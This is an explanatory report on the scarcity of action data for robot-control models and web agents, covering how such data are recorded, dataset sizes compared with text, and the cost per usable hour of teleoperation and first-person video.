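# Why robots and web agents are short of training data, and what that means for forecasts and safety tests

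## What robots and web agents learn from

Robot-control models and web agents are AI systems that act as well as write. A robot-control model takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the movements of an arm and gripper. A web agent takes in a goal and a view of a browser or desktop and outputs clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. Developers train both much as they train chatbots, by showing a neural network many examples of correct outputs and adjusting it until its own outputs come close. People had written a huge amount of text before anyone thought of training a model on it, but hardly anyone had recorded what a hand or a mouse did from moment to moment, so somebody has to make most of those records. They remain orders of magnitude scarcer than the images and text used to train general-purpose models, as Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) note in *Transferring the Intelligence of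 VLMs to Robotic Control*.

### Three training examples

| | Text | Robot | Web agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | "The kettle began to" | Camera images, the arm's current position, and the instruction "grasp cube and drop it onto the plate" | A screenshot, a list of the steps so far, and the goal of exporting a document as a PDF |
| Correct output | "whistle" | The next few movements, each a set of numbers | The next click, with its screen coordinates |
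| Source of the correct output | The next word on the page | Sensors that ran while somebody moved the robot | Software that logged what somebody clicked |

When a model learns from text, the label is the next word. As Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot*, one passage yields many examples because a developer can cut it off at any point and have the model predict what follows. A long web page holds thousands of labels that nobody had to add.

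A training example for a robot usually begins with a recording of someone doing the task. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely while its cameras and joint sensors record. This is expensive, but it guarantees that the robot can make the recorded movements. The record of one attempt at a task, stored as a sequence of observations and actions, is called a trajectory. The action paired with each observation is its action label.

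The format of that label varies. In *CLAP* (2026), one action is seven numbers: three for how far the gripper moves along each axis, three for how far it turns, and one for whether it is open or closed. The model outputs eight such actions at a time, as 56 integers. The robot model in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) outputs joint angles and gripper commands at a rate of fifty per second.

Such numbers fit one particular combination of joints, gripper and cameras, which roboticists call the embodiment. The same joint angles would put a longer arm's gripper in a different place. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026) reduced this mismatch by describing each arm movement relative to the gripper's current pose and giving every gripper the same axes, so that moving "forward" produces similar numbers on any arm. This method cannot supply labels for a waist or wheeled base that the recorded robot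 did not have, so the Xiaomi team left missing parts out of the error calculation.

For a web agent, *OpenCUA* (2025) defines a trajectory as an instruction followed by alternating screenshots and actions, where an action might be a click at a given position with a given mouse button. *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns a trajectory of N steps into N training examples. Each example contains the goal, the earlier actions in words and the current screenshot, and the model has to output the next action as both a description and an executable command. Other agents read the page's code, either alongside the screenshot or instead of it. *Watch and Learn* (2025) uses pixels alone, on the grounds that page code is often incomplete or unavailable.

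So a trajectory, like a page of text, yields many labels, but someone had to perform it while it was being recorded. Counting labels also overstates the amount of data, because two robot observations a fiftieth of a second apart are nearly the same picture. The Xiaomi team add that teleoperated data tend to cover a narrow range of tasks and places.

### The behaviour-cloning objective

Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce the actions that a demonstrator took. Xiaomi Robotics write the objective as

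$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o_t,\,l,\,a_{t:t+H})\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t, l)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at moment $t$, $l$ is the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the recorded sequence of movements starting at that moment, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to those movements. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, on average over the dataset, given the camera images and the instruction. The logarithm makes the penalty large for confident mistakes. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gives a probability of 0.01.

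Language models are trained on the same quantity, except that they predict the next word instead of the movement. *LAP* (2026) turns robot movements into short verbal descriptions and applies the language-modelling loss unchanged. Liu and colleagues use an objective of the same form for computer agents, with the history of earlier steps added to the input.

Unlike words, which come from a fixed list, movements are continuous. One solution, used in *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), is to divide each dimension of movement into 256 bins and assign a token (the unit of text that a language model outputs) to each bin, so that an action becomes a short string of numbers. Many newer models use flow matching instead. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) blends the recorded movement with random noise and trains the network to predict the direction from the noise back to the recording.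 In use, the model starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions for four steps. This method can represent several good ways of doing the same thing, rather than averaging them. If some operators reach around a cup on the left and others on the right, a robot that follows the average path will knock the cup over.

The training objective doesn't measure whether the task succeeded. A movement that differs from the operator's counts as an error even if it would have worked just as well, and the model learns to copy clumsy demonstrations as closely as good ones.

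### What a pretrained model already contributes

Developers usually build a robot model from a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them, rather than training one from scratch. Brohan and colleagues trained such a model further on a mix of robot trajectories and some of its original web data, and called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Their robot could place an object on a particular number or icon, although no robot demonstration had included such a command. With added reasoning in text, it could choose a rock as an improvised hammer. The model had learned what a hammer is for from web data, so it needed the robot data only to connect that knowledge to movement. Its physical skills, however, stayed within the range of those in the robot data.

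According to *VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model must learn more than the task from trajectories. It must also learn which coordinate frame the numbers refer to, how distances in the image correspond to distances in the room, and how the particular robot's joints relate to the motion of its gripper. Yi and colleagues tried to supply much of this directly by drawing the gripper's axes onto the image from the wrist camera, adding the distance to the nearest surface, and letting the model write its movements as text. With no robot training, the model grasped a cucumber in 93% of trials and closed a laptop in every trial. It folded a towel in only a third of trials and generally failed at harder tasks, such as hanging a cup on a peg. A conventional VLA with fifty demonstrations of the towel task folded it in 80% of trials. An engineer can therefore write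 down the conventions that a model would otherwise learn from action data, but the skills so far take practice or examples.

A larger pretrained model also reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Yu and colleagues left a vision-language model of 552 billion parameters unchanged and trained only the part that produces movement. On one set of simulated tabletop tasks, ten demonstrations per task gave 87.8% success, compared with 85.6% for a two-billion-parameter model with fifty. In simulated kitchens, though, adding demonstrations helped more than using a larger model. With thirty demonstrations per task, replacing the smaller models with the large one raised success from between 22 and 26% to 30.7%. Increasing the number of demonstrations to a hundred raised it to 54.9%.

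Earlier general-purpose models could plan a robot's task but needed a separate robot model to carry out the steps. Since September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has been able to specify the gripper's positions itself, as Williams (2026) describes in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured 40% success on real robots without any specialised action model, but only 11.1% on simulated tasks that required exact alignment and combined turning and moving. In November 2026, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% on sixteen real two-armed tasks, up from GPT-6 Astra's 19.6% two months earlier, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

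Demonstrations are no longer used only for training. Guo and colleagues put one worked example in a general model's prompt, without changing its parameters, and its success rate on a simulated benchmark rose from 53.2% to 73.6%.

In a simulated locomotion run in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), each call to the model took about forty seconds, and the simulation had to pause during each call. For now, action data mostly give robots precision and quick reactions, but they are not the only way to get a robot to move.

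### Pretraining, post-training and missing labels

Robot developers have also adopted the two-stage training used for language models. Pretraining comes first and uses a large, mixed dataset. Post-training then prepares the model for particular bodies, tasks or instructions. ("Pretraining" can also refer to the earlier training of the vision-language model inside a VLA.) Xiaomi Robotics pretrained on recordings from handheld grippers, with no robot present, and then post-trained mainly on robot data, using the kind of commands people actually give.

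*$\pi_0$* (2024) explains why both stages help. Clean demonstrations rarely contain mistakes, so a model trained only on them gets few or no examples of how to recover from one. Messier data contain recoveries but do not teach efficient movement. The post-training stage in *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) therefore kept only successful episodes below a certain length. It also kept web data to preserve what the model had learned about language and images.

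Much potential training material shows what happened without recording the actions people took. A video software tutorial, for example, shows the screen changing but usually comes with no log of clicks. Two kinds of model address this problem. In a single step of a trajectory, there is a screen before the action, the action itself, and a screen after it. An inverse dynamics model infers the action from the two screens, while a world model predicts the second screen from the first screen and the action. *Watch and Learn* trains an inverse dynamics model on recorded computer use, then applies it to tutorial videos to produce trajectories with estimated action labels. Training the inverse dynamics model requires some real action labels, and errors in its estimates carry over to any model trained on them.

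### Imitation and trial and error

A model can also learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. It tries a task, receives a reward, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) defines the goal without reference to a demonstrator's actions, as the highest expected total reward over an attempt, with later rewards usually counting for less.

Trial and error allows a model to find methods that nobody showed it. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), computer agents could issue one action per turn or several in a row, and during training they began to group actions without being told to. Trial and error has different requirements from imitation. The agent needs a practice environment, which is a copy of a website, program or physical scene that developers can reset after each attempt, and a verifier, which is a program or model that judges whether the attempt succeeded.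 It also needs to succeed occasionally. If every attempt fails and scores zero, the scores provide no information about what to change, which is one reason developers commonly start with imitation and add trial and error afterwards.

### Too few, too poor, or missing altogether

The research organisation Forethought distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), an essay arguing that data shortages would slow a rapid self-improvement of AI without stopping it. Data fall short in quantity when there are too few examples of the sort one already has, in quality when the examples teach the right skills but demonstrate them badly, and in coverage when no example shows the skill at all. Forethought's examples of poor coverage include operating factory machines, and building a financial model in Excel step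 by step when the data contain only finished spreadsheets.

As in the spreadsheet case, the web contains many finished documents, completed bookings and published pages, but very little record of the clicks that produced them. Web agents can therefore be short of training data despite the size of the web. For robots, people often complain about the quality of the data. Teleoperators often cannot feel what the gripper touches, and Potter understands that only a fraction of their recordings are useful for training.

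A model can score respectably even when its training data has gaps in coverage. *LangForce* (2026) describes a VLA trained on camera images without instructions. Across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the version that received instructions. The training and test scenes were so alike that the images alone nearly determined what to do. Such a dataset barely covers the skill of following instructions, and more recordings of the same scenes would not fill that gap.

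Fixing one data shortage can worsen another. If an operator drops a cup, picks it up and finishes the task, a filter for clean demonstrations would discard the recording, which may be the only example of what to do after dropping a cup. The total number of hours or trajectories in a dataset doesn't show which kinds of examples have been lost.

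## How much action data exists compared with text

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Goldberg (2025), *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a current vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset reported by then contained about one year of data.

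### Where the 100,000 years come from

The editorial does not spell out the calculation, but credits a 2024 post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence for the conversion from tokens to time. A version for text is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, that a token is three quarters of a word on average, and that somebody reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping:

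$$\frac{15\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}\times 0.75\ \text{words per token}}{250\ \text{words per minute}} = 4.5\times10^{10}\ \text{minutes}\approx 86{,}000\ \text{years}$$

That is 750 million hours. Goldberg later described the 100,000 years as text alone in an interview with UC Berkeley News, published in The Robot Report as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). That description fits this calculation better than the editorial's mention of images does.

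The assumed reading speed makes little difference. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) uses 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word, at which rate the same 15 trillion tokens would take 73,000 years to read. The post's own total is 20,000 years only because it implies a smaller training set of about four trillion tokens.

The choice of training set matters far more. Potter gives about 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, the 2020 language model, and tens of trillions for the largest models today. He also cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has around 300 trillion tokens of accessible, good-quality text. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3's training text would take 1,700 years to read and the whole stock 1.7 million years. Goldberg's figure therefore fits language models of roughly the mid-2020s, and is about fifty times too large for GPT-3.

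For robots, a year means about 8,770 hours of recording, which many operators and robots produced in parallel. Goldberg doesn't name the dataset, but it is close in size to the training data for $\pi_0$, which exceeds 10,000 hours. The same editorial reports that Ambi's machines had logged more, 22 years of data (about 190,000 hours), while sorting over 100 million packages. Those machines mostly run without an operator and do one job in one kind of place, so their logs are a poor substitute for the varied recordings a general-purpose robot would need.

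### The datasets so far

Public robot recordings are still scarce. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they total at most about 20,000 hours, roughly as much as a single laboratory may hold privately. Fifty people took twelve months to collect the 350 hours of robot-arm recordings in DROID, a widely used dataset.

Some private collections seemed to exceed these numbers within months of the editorial. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist announced 270,000 hours of manipulation data in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. It was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, which is more than Goldberg's one year. The announcement used the phrase "robot data operations" and compared the collection with the largest robotics datasets. In April 2026, however, when Generalist introduced the successor model GEN-1 with over half a million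 hours, it explained that the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 had trained on no robot data. The hours came from people wearing pincers that record small movements and images as they work. A news report, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, calls these pincers "data hands".

Most of the other large collections also record people. Some use handheld grippers, as in the Xiaomi dataset, and others are first-person video from a head-mounted camera, sometimes with tracked hand positions. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* is video of factory workers. Lightwheel's EgoSuite-Open100K has two parts, *EgoStandard* and *EgoPro*, and *EgoPro* adds cameras on the wrists. The newest collection is NVIDIA's Human-1M, which O’Shei (2026) described on 21 November in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*.

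| Dataset | Date | Hours | Type of recording | Public? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | About 2,000–3,000 | Robots (60 pooled datasets) | Yes | Ma and colleagues |
| DROID | 2024 | 350 | Teleoperated robot arms | Yes | Ma and colleagues |
| Training data for $\pi_0$ | 2024 | Over 10,000 | Robots of seven types | No | Ma and colleagues |
| AgiBot World | 2025 | 2,976 | Fleet of 100 teleoperated robots | Yes | Ma and colleagues |
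| GEN-0 | Nov 2025 | 270,000 | People with wearable devices | No | Generalist |
| Egocentric-100K | 2025 | 100,405 | First-person video | Yes | Build AI |
| GEN-1 | Apr 2026 | Over 500,000 | People with wearable devices | No | Generalist |
| HumanNet | By June 2026 | 1,000,000 | First- and third-person video from the web | Yes | Ma and colleagues |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, pretraining | July 2026 | Over 100,000 | People with handheld grippers | No release announced | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
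| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, in-house robot data | July 2026 | Over 7,200 | Robots | No release announced | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| EgoSuite-Open100K | By Sept 2026 | 100,000 planned | First-person video with hand positions | On request | Lightwheel |
| Human-1M | Nov 2026 | 1,000,000 | First-person video with head and hand tracking | 100,000 hours | O’Shei |

A few of these entries are uncertain. Stephens, in *EgoSuite-Open100K*, reports that the dataset opened with its first 10,000 hours. Lightwheel's own pages still describe the durations as planned, but Paxton (2026), in *Ep#102*, wrote in September that the company had released all 100,000 hours. Generalist may well hold more data than the table shows, since its August 2026 announcement, *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, gives no new total. *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, by the data-labelling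 vendor Labellerr, also credits Build AI with a follow-up of about a million hours in April 2026.

The robot rows in the table add up to about 24,000 hours. The rows for recordings of people add up to some 2.8 million, if GEN-1's total includes GEN-0's and EgoSuite reaches its planned size. Some of the video collections may overlap, and other companies may have robot fleets whose hours they don't publish. Still, robots account for under 1% of the hours in the table and very little of the growth since 2025. Their share can be even smaller in individual training sets. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) combines 32,041 hours of human video with about 88 hours from a humanoid robot.

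A collection of a million hours, or about 114 years, reduces the gap with 750 million hours of reading from 86,000-fold to 750-fold. It is about a fifteenth of GPT-3's reading time. For public robot recordings alone, the gap is still more than 37,000-fold.

### Hours, trajectories and frames

These ratios treat an hour of reading and an hour of movement as the same amount of data, but they change a great deal if we count tokens and recorded numbers instead of hours. At 250 words a minute, a person reads 20,000 tokens in an hour. A robot that records seven numbers fifty times a second produces 1.26 million numbers in an hour. A year of continuous recording produces about 11 billion numbers, and 15 trillion tokens is only about 1,400 times as many.

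This count overstates how much data the robot has, because successive readings are nearly identical. Video has the same problem. Egocentric-100K contains 10.8 billion frames because its cameras took thirty a second, and doubling the frame rate would have doubled the count without recording any more work. Text also contains repetition, but its word count doesn't depend on a sampling rate. There does not seem to be an agreed discount for near-identical frames, which is a good reason to be wary of any single ratio of action data to text.

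Trajectory counts don't depend on frame rate, but they are hard to compare because developers cut their recordings to very different lengths. *EWAM* (2026) has 300,000 robot trajectories totaling about 1,800 hours, an average of 22 seconds each. The human-video portion of *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) has nearly 1.5 million episodes but only 1,479 hours, an average of less than four seconds each. The second collection therefore has five times as many episodes as the first but fewer hours of data. Goldberg describes a typical teleoperated trajectory as a few minutes of video. The table uses hours because they mean the same thing in every dataset.

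Even so, many recorded hours are never used to train a model. *Ego Guidance* (2026) kept only successful DROID episodes in which the robot moved and the instructions and action labels were valid. That left 230 hours, or 66%. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) kept about 40,744 of HumanNet's million hours, or 4%. The team was selecting data for a 50,000-hour corpus as well as cleaning it, so the other 96% is not necessarily useless. But HumanNet's total is a poor guide to how many hours a given developer will train on.

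The hours of video also differ in how much information about movement they include. Build AI's description of Egocentric-100K lists video and camera calibration but no hand positions or actions, and *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a collection of first-person video of skilled work, is explicitly action-free. Developers who want action labels for such video have to estimate them. Human-1M and EgoSuite-Open100K include tracked hands, which makes estimation easier, but a hand position is still not a command for a particular robot's joints.

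Variety is harder to measure. Ma and colleagues drew samples of about two hours each from a pool of robot recordings and a pool of first-person video. The robots moved less smoothly, stood idle more, and repeated a narrower range of actions on objects than the people in the video. Two hours is a small sample from pools of 5,000 hours, but a plausible explanation is that a robot at a fixed workstation has limited reach and its operators usually follow a script. If so, another thousand hours at the same workstations would add less than the first thousand did. Generalist compared its own pretraining datasets and similarly concluded that quality and diversity mattered more than volume.

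### What the gap measures

Even with a perfect unit, the 100,000 years would describe how much text developers gave to language models, not how much experience a robot needs. People learn to write after reading a tiny fraction of that text. Nobody knows how much experience a general-purpose robot needs, and we can't work it out from the ratio alone.

In the UC Berkeley News interview, Goldberg argued that robots will need much more training data than language models because training them is much more complex. The main reason to expect them to need less is that most robot models inherit knowledge from the web. The Xiaomi team, for example, used its 100,000 hours to train a model that started from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model already trained on web data. To that extent, comparing one year of robot data with 100,000 years of reading separates two kinds of data that the same model uses together.

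This argument is weaker for contact, force and timing. Web pages contribute much less to these than to recognising objects and understanding instructions, so the shortage of recordings remains. Developers also differ in how much they rely on inherited knowledge. Generalist reports that it trained GEN-1 from scratch on its half million hours of physical data and then needed only about one hour of robot data for each task it demonstrated. The large collection was recorded without robots, so this result is another reason not to take the gap literally.

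The gap does reflect a difference in supply. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of usable text is about twenty times the 15 trillion tokens in the calculation above, and people wrote that text for purposes other than training models. There is no comparable stock of teleoperation data, which operators have to produce in real time. Goldberg told UC Berkeley News that eight hours of an operator's work yields eight hours of data.

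Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, roughly a third of his figure for text, and many of the videos show people using their hands to cook, fold laundry or do other tasks. He excludes this material because recovering the precise three-dimensional motion of fingers and objects from flat video is extremely difficult, and he does not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. His ratio of 100,000 to one therefore applies only to recordings with precise robot commands. The gap would nearly disappear if robots could learn just by watching video, and the ratio matters less the more they can learn from recordings with approximate labels or none.

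## Why recorded actions cost more than text

AI developers found most of their text already written, but they usually have to pay for recordings of people's wrist movements or clicks. Much of the paid working time produces no usable data.

### How little of a working day becomes data

Recording a task takes at least as long as doing it, so Goldberg's figure of eight hours of data from eight hours of an operator's work is an upper limit. Operators actually collect much less, partly because somebody has to put the cup back where it started after every attempt.

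*Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) compares teleoperating a robot with filming a person who does the same tasks by hand. An hour of one person's time produced 214 filmed demonstrations or 38 teleoperated ones. Teleoperation took two people, who together recorded 28 minutes of footage an hour, or 14 minutes per person. One person with a fixed camera recorded 45 minutes in an hour. Hands are also faster than a teleoperated robot, so the average demonstration lasted about 13 seconds by hand and 22 seconds by robot. The two people teleoperating completed 76 demonstrations an hour, or one every 47 seconds. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports nearly the same figure, 48 seconds per demonstration including resets.

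Some of the footage is too poor to keep. *SiMDex* (2026) kept about 12.4 hours of teleoperated assembly work, roughly half of what its operators had recorded. Much of the rest came from early sessions, when the operators were still learning and made more mistakes. If the pair above also lost half their footage, they would produce 14 minutes of good data per hour of joint work.

Commercial data factories seem to do worse than these laboratories. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot runs one in Shanghai, where Chen, reporting for the South China Morning Post, saw a kitchen counter, a milk-tea stand and a shirt to be folded in one room. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a July 2026 issue of the newsletter Inside China's Machine, pieces together the factory's output from press visits. Each robot has at least one operator, and some tasks need a second person to reset the scene. In June 2025 a reporter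 visited a drinks-shop station that recorded about 200 clips a day. Staff moved the items after every take and changed the cups and bags after every ten. At AgiBot's average clip length of 10.7 seconds, that is about 36 minutes of data a day.

The average for the whole building was much lower. It had collected just over a million clips in about nine months, or 6.6 minutes per robot per day if it had a hundred robots throughout. That average includes the start-up period, breakdowns and days off. According to the newsletter, thirteen Google DeepMind robots recorded about 130,000 trajectories in seventeen months. If their clips were as long as AgiBot's, each robot averaged three and a half minutes a day.

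A well-run site can probably record more per robot each day. Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* reported in September 2026 that a Beijing facility with over 150 robots had delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside clients. Recording that much with 150 robots would take eleven months at 36 minutes a day each, or five years at 6.6 minutes. The comparison is rough because the facility also has more than a hundred recording devices that work without a robot.

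### The cost of a usable hour

A simple formula combines these costs:

$$C=\frac{w+e+s}{k}+a$$

Here $C$ is the cost of one usable hour of recording. For each hour of work, $w$ is the total wages of everyone present, $e$ is the cost of the equipment and $s$ is the cost of the site. $k$ is the share of working time that becomes usable recording, and $a$ is the cost of checking, segmenting and describing one usable hour. Halving $k$ doubles the wage, equipment and site costs of each usable hour, so the amount of usable recording produced in a working day can matter more than the wage.

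For teleoperation in China, the newsletter uses wages of 21 to 26 yuan an hour (about $3 to $4) and shifts of 7.5 to 9.5 hours. For the robot it takes the average price of a humanoid from the manufacturer Leju, 308,100 yuan, which comes to 281 yuan a day over three years. With the shorter shift, the robot costs 37.5 yuan per working hour, and 36 minutes of data is 7.9% of the shift. Leaving out the site and annotation,

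$$C=\frac{21+37.5}{0.079}\approx 740\ \text{yuan}$$

With the higher wage and longer shift, the cost is about 890 yuan. At the building's average of 6.6 minutes a day, it rises to between 4,000 and 4,800 yuan. This estimate is probably too high because it includes a full shift's wages for every robot on every calendar day, even when the robot was idle.

Buyers pay about 500 to 1,000 yuan for such an hour, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an investigation for the Chinese business site Huxiu. So even a busy station may barely cover the cost of its operator and robot. The newsletter suggests that China's data factories may be selling below cost, though this depends partly on its assumption about how long a robot lasts. A five-year life would lower the busy station's cost to between 550 and 700 yuan.

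Recording without a robot makes $e$ much smaller and $k$ much larger. Mifeng, a company that AgiBot incubated, rents out a portable recorder for up to 39 yuan a day, or about 5 yuan per working hour. 易 tried the scheme by filming half an hour of chores, such as wiping a table, and the platform accepted twenty-odd minutes. One attempt by a beginner is weak evidence, but it suggests that $k$ is around 70%.

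Recordings from handheld grippers are hard to price separately because the going rate for recordings made without a robot, 100 to 300 yuan an hour, covers all portable devices. If a set of grippers costs twice as much to rent as Mifeng's recorder and its user earns 21 yuan an hour, an hour of usable recording costs $(21+10)/0.7$, or about 44 yuan, before annotation.

A report by the news site Rest of World, republished by Scroll.in, describes Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in her fifties who records first-person video of her chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan an hour. With Mifeng's rental price and the same 70%, that gives about 36 yuan. Capture can be cheaper when people record a job they would be doing anyway. 易 interviewed a seamstress whose factory pays her an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear a head camera at her sewing machine, for which the formula gives 21 yuan. This is about as close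 as physical work comes to web text, because the employer has already paid for the movements for another reason.

| Recording method | Wages per hour | Equipment per hour | Share kept | Capture cost per usable hour | Typical selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, busy station | 21–26 | 30–37 | 6–8% | 740–890 | 500–1,000 |
| Handheld gripper | 21 | 10 (assumed) | 70% | 44 | 100–300 |
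| First-person video, at home | 20 | 5 | 70% | 36 | 100–300 |
| First-person video, at an existing job | 10 | 5 | 70% | 21 | 100–300 |

*All amounts are in yuan and leave out the site, management and annotation.*

American wages raise the costs but don't change their order. *EgoMirror* (2026) uses a labour rate of $17.44 an hour, based on what packing workers earn. Ma and colleagues put even a low-cost teleoperation station at about $20,000, or $3.30 an hour if it lasts 6,000 working hours. If two people together record 28 minutes of footage an hour, teleoperation costs about $82 per hour of footage, or $164 per usable hour if half the footage is unusable. A person filming alone costs $23 per hour of footage. *EgoMirror* gives commercial list prices of $1 to $3 for a robot episode of 15 to 30 seconds, or $120 to $720 an hour.

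These are prices for hours, and an hour of video may not teach a robot as much as an hour of teleoperation.

### Preparing the footage

A teleoperated robot logs its own movements, but a head camera records only pictures, so people or software have to select the useful parts, cut them into separate actions, describe each one and often estimate the hand positions. An unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that this preparation costs 500 to 700 yuan an hour, compared with about 100 yuan for capture, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). The expert's capture figure is well above the 21 to 36 yuan in the table, perhaps because it includes recruitment, management and the layers of subcontractors that 易 describes.

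On these estimates, an hour of fully prepared video costs 600 to 800 yuan. That is close to the cost of teleoperation before annotation, and at least twice the highest selling price for portable recordings. The two sets of figures can hardly be for the same product. A plausible explanation is that the lower prices are for ordinary footage with light processing, while the expert was thinking of custom orders with detailed labels.

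Ma and colleagues regard preparation as a one-time computing cost that developers can automate, unlike an operator's wages, which recur with every hour recorded. 조 (2026), in *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, reports that one American customer was asking the video-analysis company TwelveLabs to process at least 7.3 million hours a year. At 500 yuan an hour, that would cost 3.65 billion yuan, or roughly $550 million. The customer is probably paying far less, which suggests that much of the work is already automated.

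The process still involves people, however. The Korean data company Crowdworks removes personal details and faulty footage and uses an AI system to propose labels, which specialists then check and correct. TwelveLabs sees particular demand for dense captioning, or detailed descriptions of how actions and objects interact from moment to moment.

Automation also costs money. The pipeline in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* replaces the human arms in a video with a robot's and estimates the robot's movements. Processing a 15-second demonstration takes about 695 seconds on one H100, a high-end AI chip, so an hour of footage takes about 46 chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $93, or 620 yuan. Most labelling needs much less computing than generating a new video, and computing tends to get cheaper, so preparation costs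 can fall further than the cost of an operator's time.

### Labels that expire and data that cannot be resold

Action labels are useful only while developers use robots with similar bodies, whereas a well-written explanation of how to boil an egg is as useful to next year's language model as to this year's. A new robot hand may need new recordings, so the owner of the old ones has to recover their cost before developers stop using the old hand. For each of four tasks, the video-conversion team recorded fifty teleoperated demonstrations on each of two robots, but needed only one set of fifty human videos for both.

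Even the human videos did not work equally well for both robots. After training on videos of a person using an air fryer, one robot opened the fryer, put an apple inside and closed the door in 60.7% of trials. The other robot trained on the same videos but never succeeded, partly because its longer fingers tended to push the fryer away. Web agents have a milder version of the problem. A recorded click position can become wrong when a company redesigns its website, even if the click's purpose stays the same.

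Owners of action data also have fewer chances to sell it. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk reported that buyers may specify the lighting, background and particular movements. They may also demand exclusive rights, which prevent the vendor from selling the recordings to anyone else. A vendor that spends 600 yuan on an hour of video can break even by charging six customers 100 yuan each, but must charge 600 if it has only one customer. By contrast, any number of developers can download the same web page.

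Vendors can lose money on a batch of recordings even after it passes their own checks. 易 found that the hours recorded, the hours the platform accepted and the hours the buyer finally accepted often differed. Buyers may return footage because it lacks movement information or shows the wrong task, and by then the vendor has paid for the labour and equipment.

Uneven data quality encourages robot companies to collect their own data. Zhang Yufeng, who runs the robot company Unbounded Dynamics, told Yicai Global that collection facilities lack the complexity of real factories and shops. Several companies have therefore set up their own collection operations. This gives them more control, but they probably pay separately to record similar tasks.

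Privacy concerns shrink the market further. A camera worn at home can capture children, letters and medicine bottles, and a recording of someone's ordinary computer use can include messages from people who never agreed to take part. Web text also contains personal information, but its authors or publishers usually chose to make it public. Removing faces and names from video adds to $a$, and footage that a company can't clean reliably reduces $k$. Recording in a mock kitchen or on a dummy account avoids much of the problem, but the data is less realistic.

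### What text would cost if its writers were paid

Copying text that already exists costs almost nothing. An hour's reading at 250 words a minute is 15,000 words, or about 90 kilobytes. Even if page code made the download twenty times larger, it would cost about a fiftieth of a cent at ten cents a gigabyte. Filtering and removing duplicates add to the cost, but programs do most of that work.

Writing the text took a huge amount of labour. Kandpal and Raffel estimated the cost of that labour in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), assuming that a person writes 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour. At those rates, the text in our hour of reading took 8.3 hours to write and would cost $32, or about 210 yuan, which is in the middle of the price range for an hour of movement recorded without a robot. At the American packing wage of $17.44, the same text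 would cost $145, not far below the $164 for teleoperation. Even at the lower wage, the 15 trillion tokens in the reading-time comparison would cost about $24 billion.

Text does not seem much cheaper to produce than recorded movement, though hours of reading and hours of movement are only loosely comparable. Text cost AI developers less because they mostly used it without paying its writers. Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers should pay, which would make data the most expensive part of building a language model. Such payments would narrow the difference in cost by making text more expensive, without making robot data any cheaper.

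### Why recordings of success are not enough

Clean demonstrations don't show how to recover from mistakes. This does more harm on longer tasks, because one error makes the next more likely. If a robot loading a dishwasher grips a plate slightly too low, the plate tilts in a way that never happened in the demonstrations, and the model's next error takes it even further from anything in the data. A web agent can have the same problem if it mistypes a date and gets an error message that isn't in any recording.

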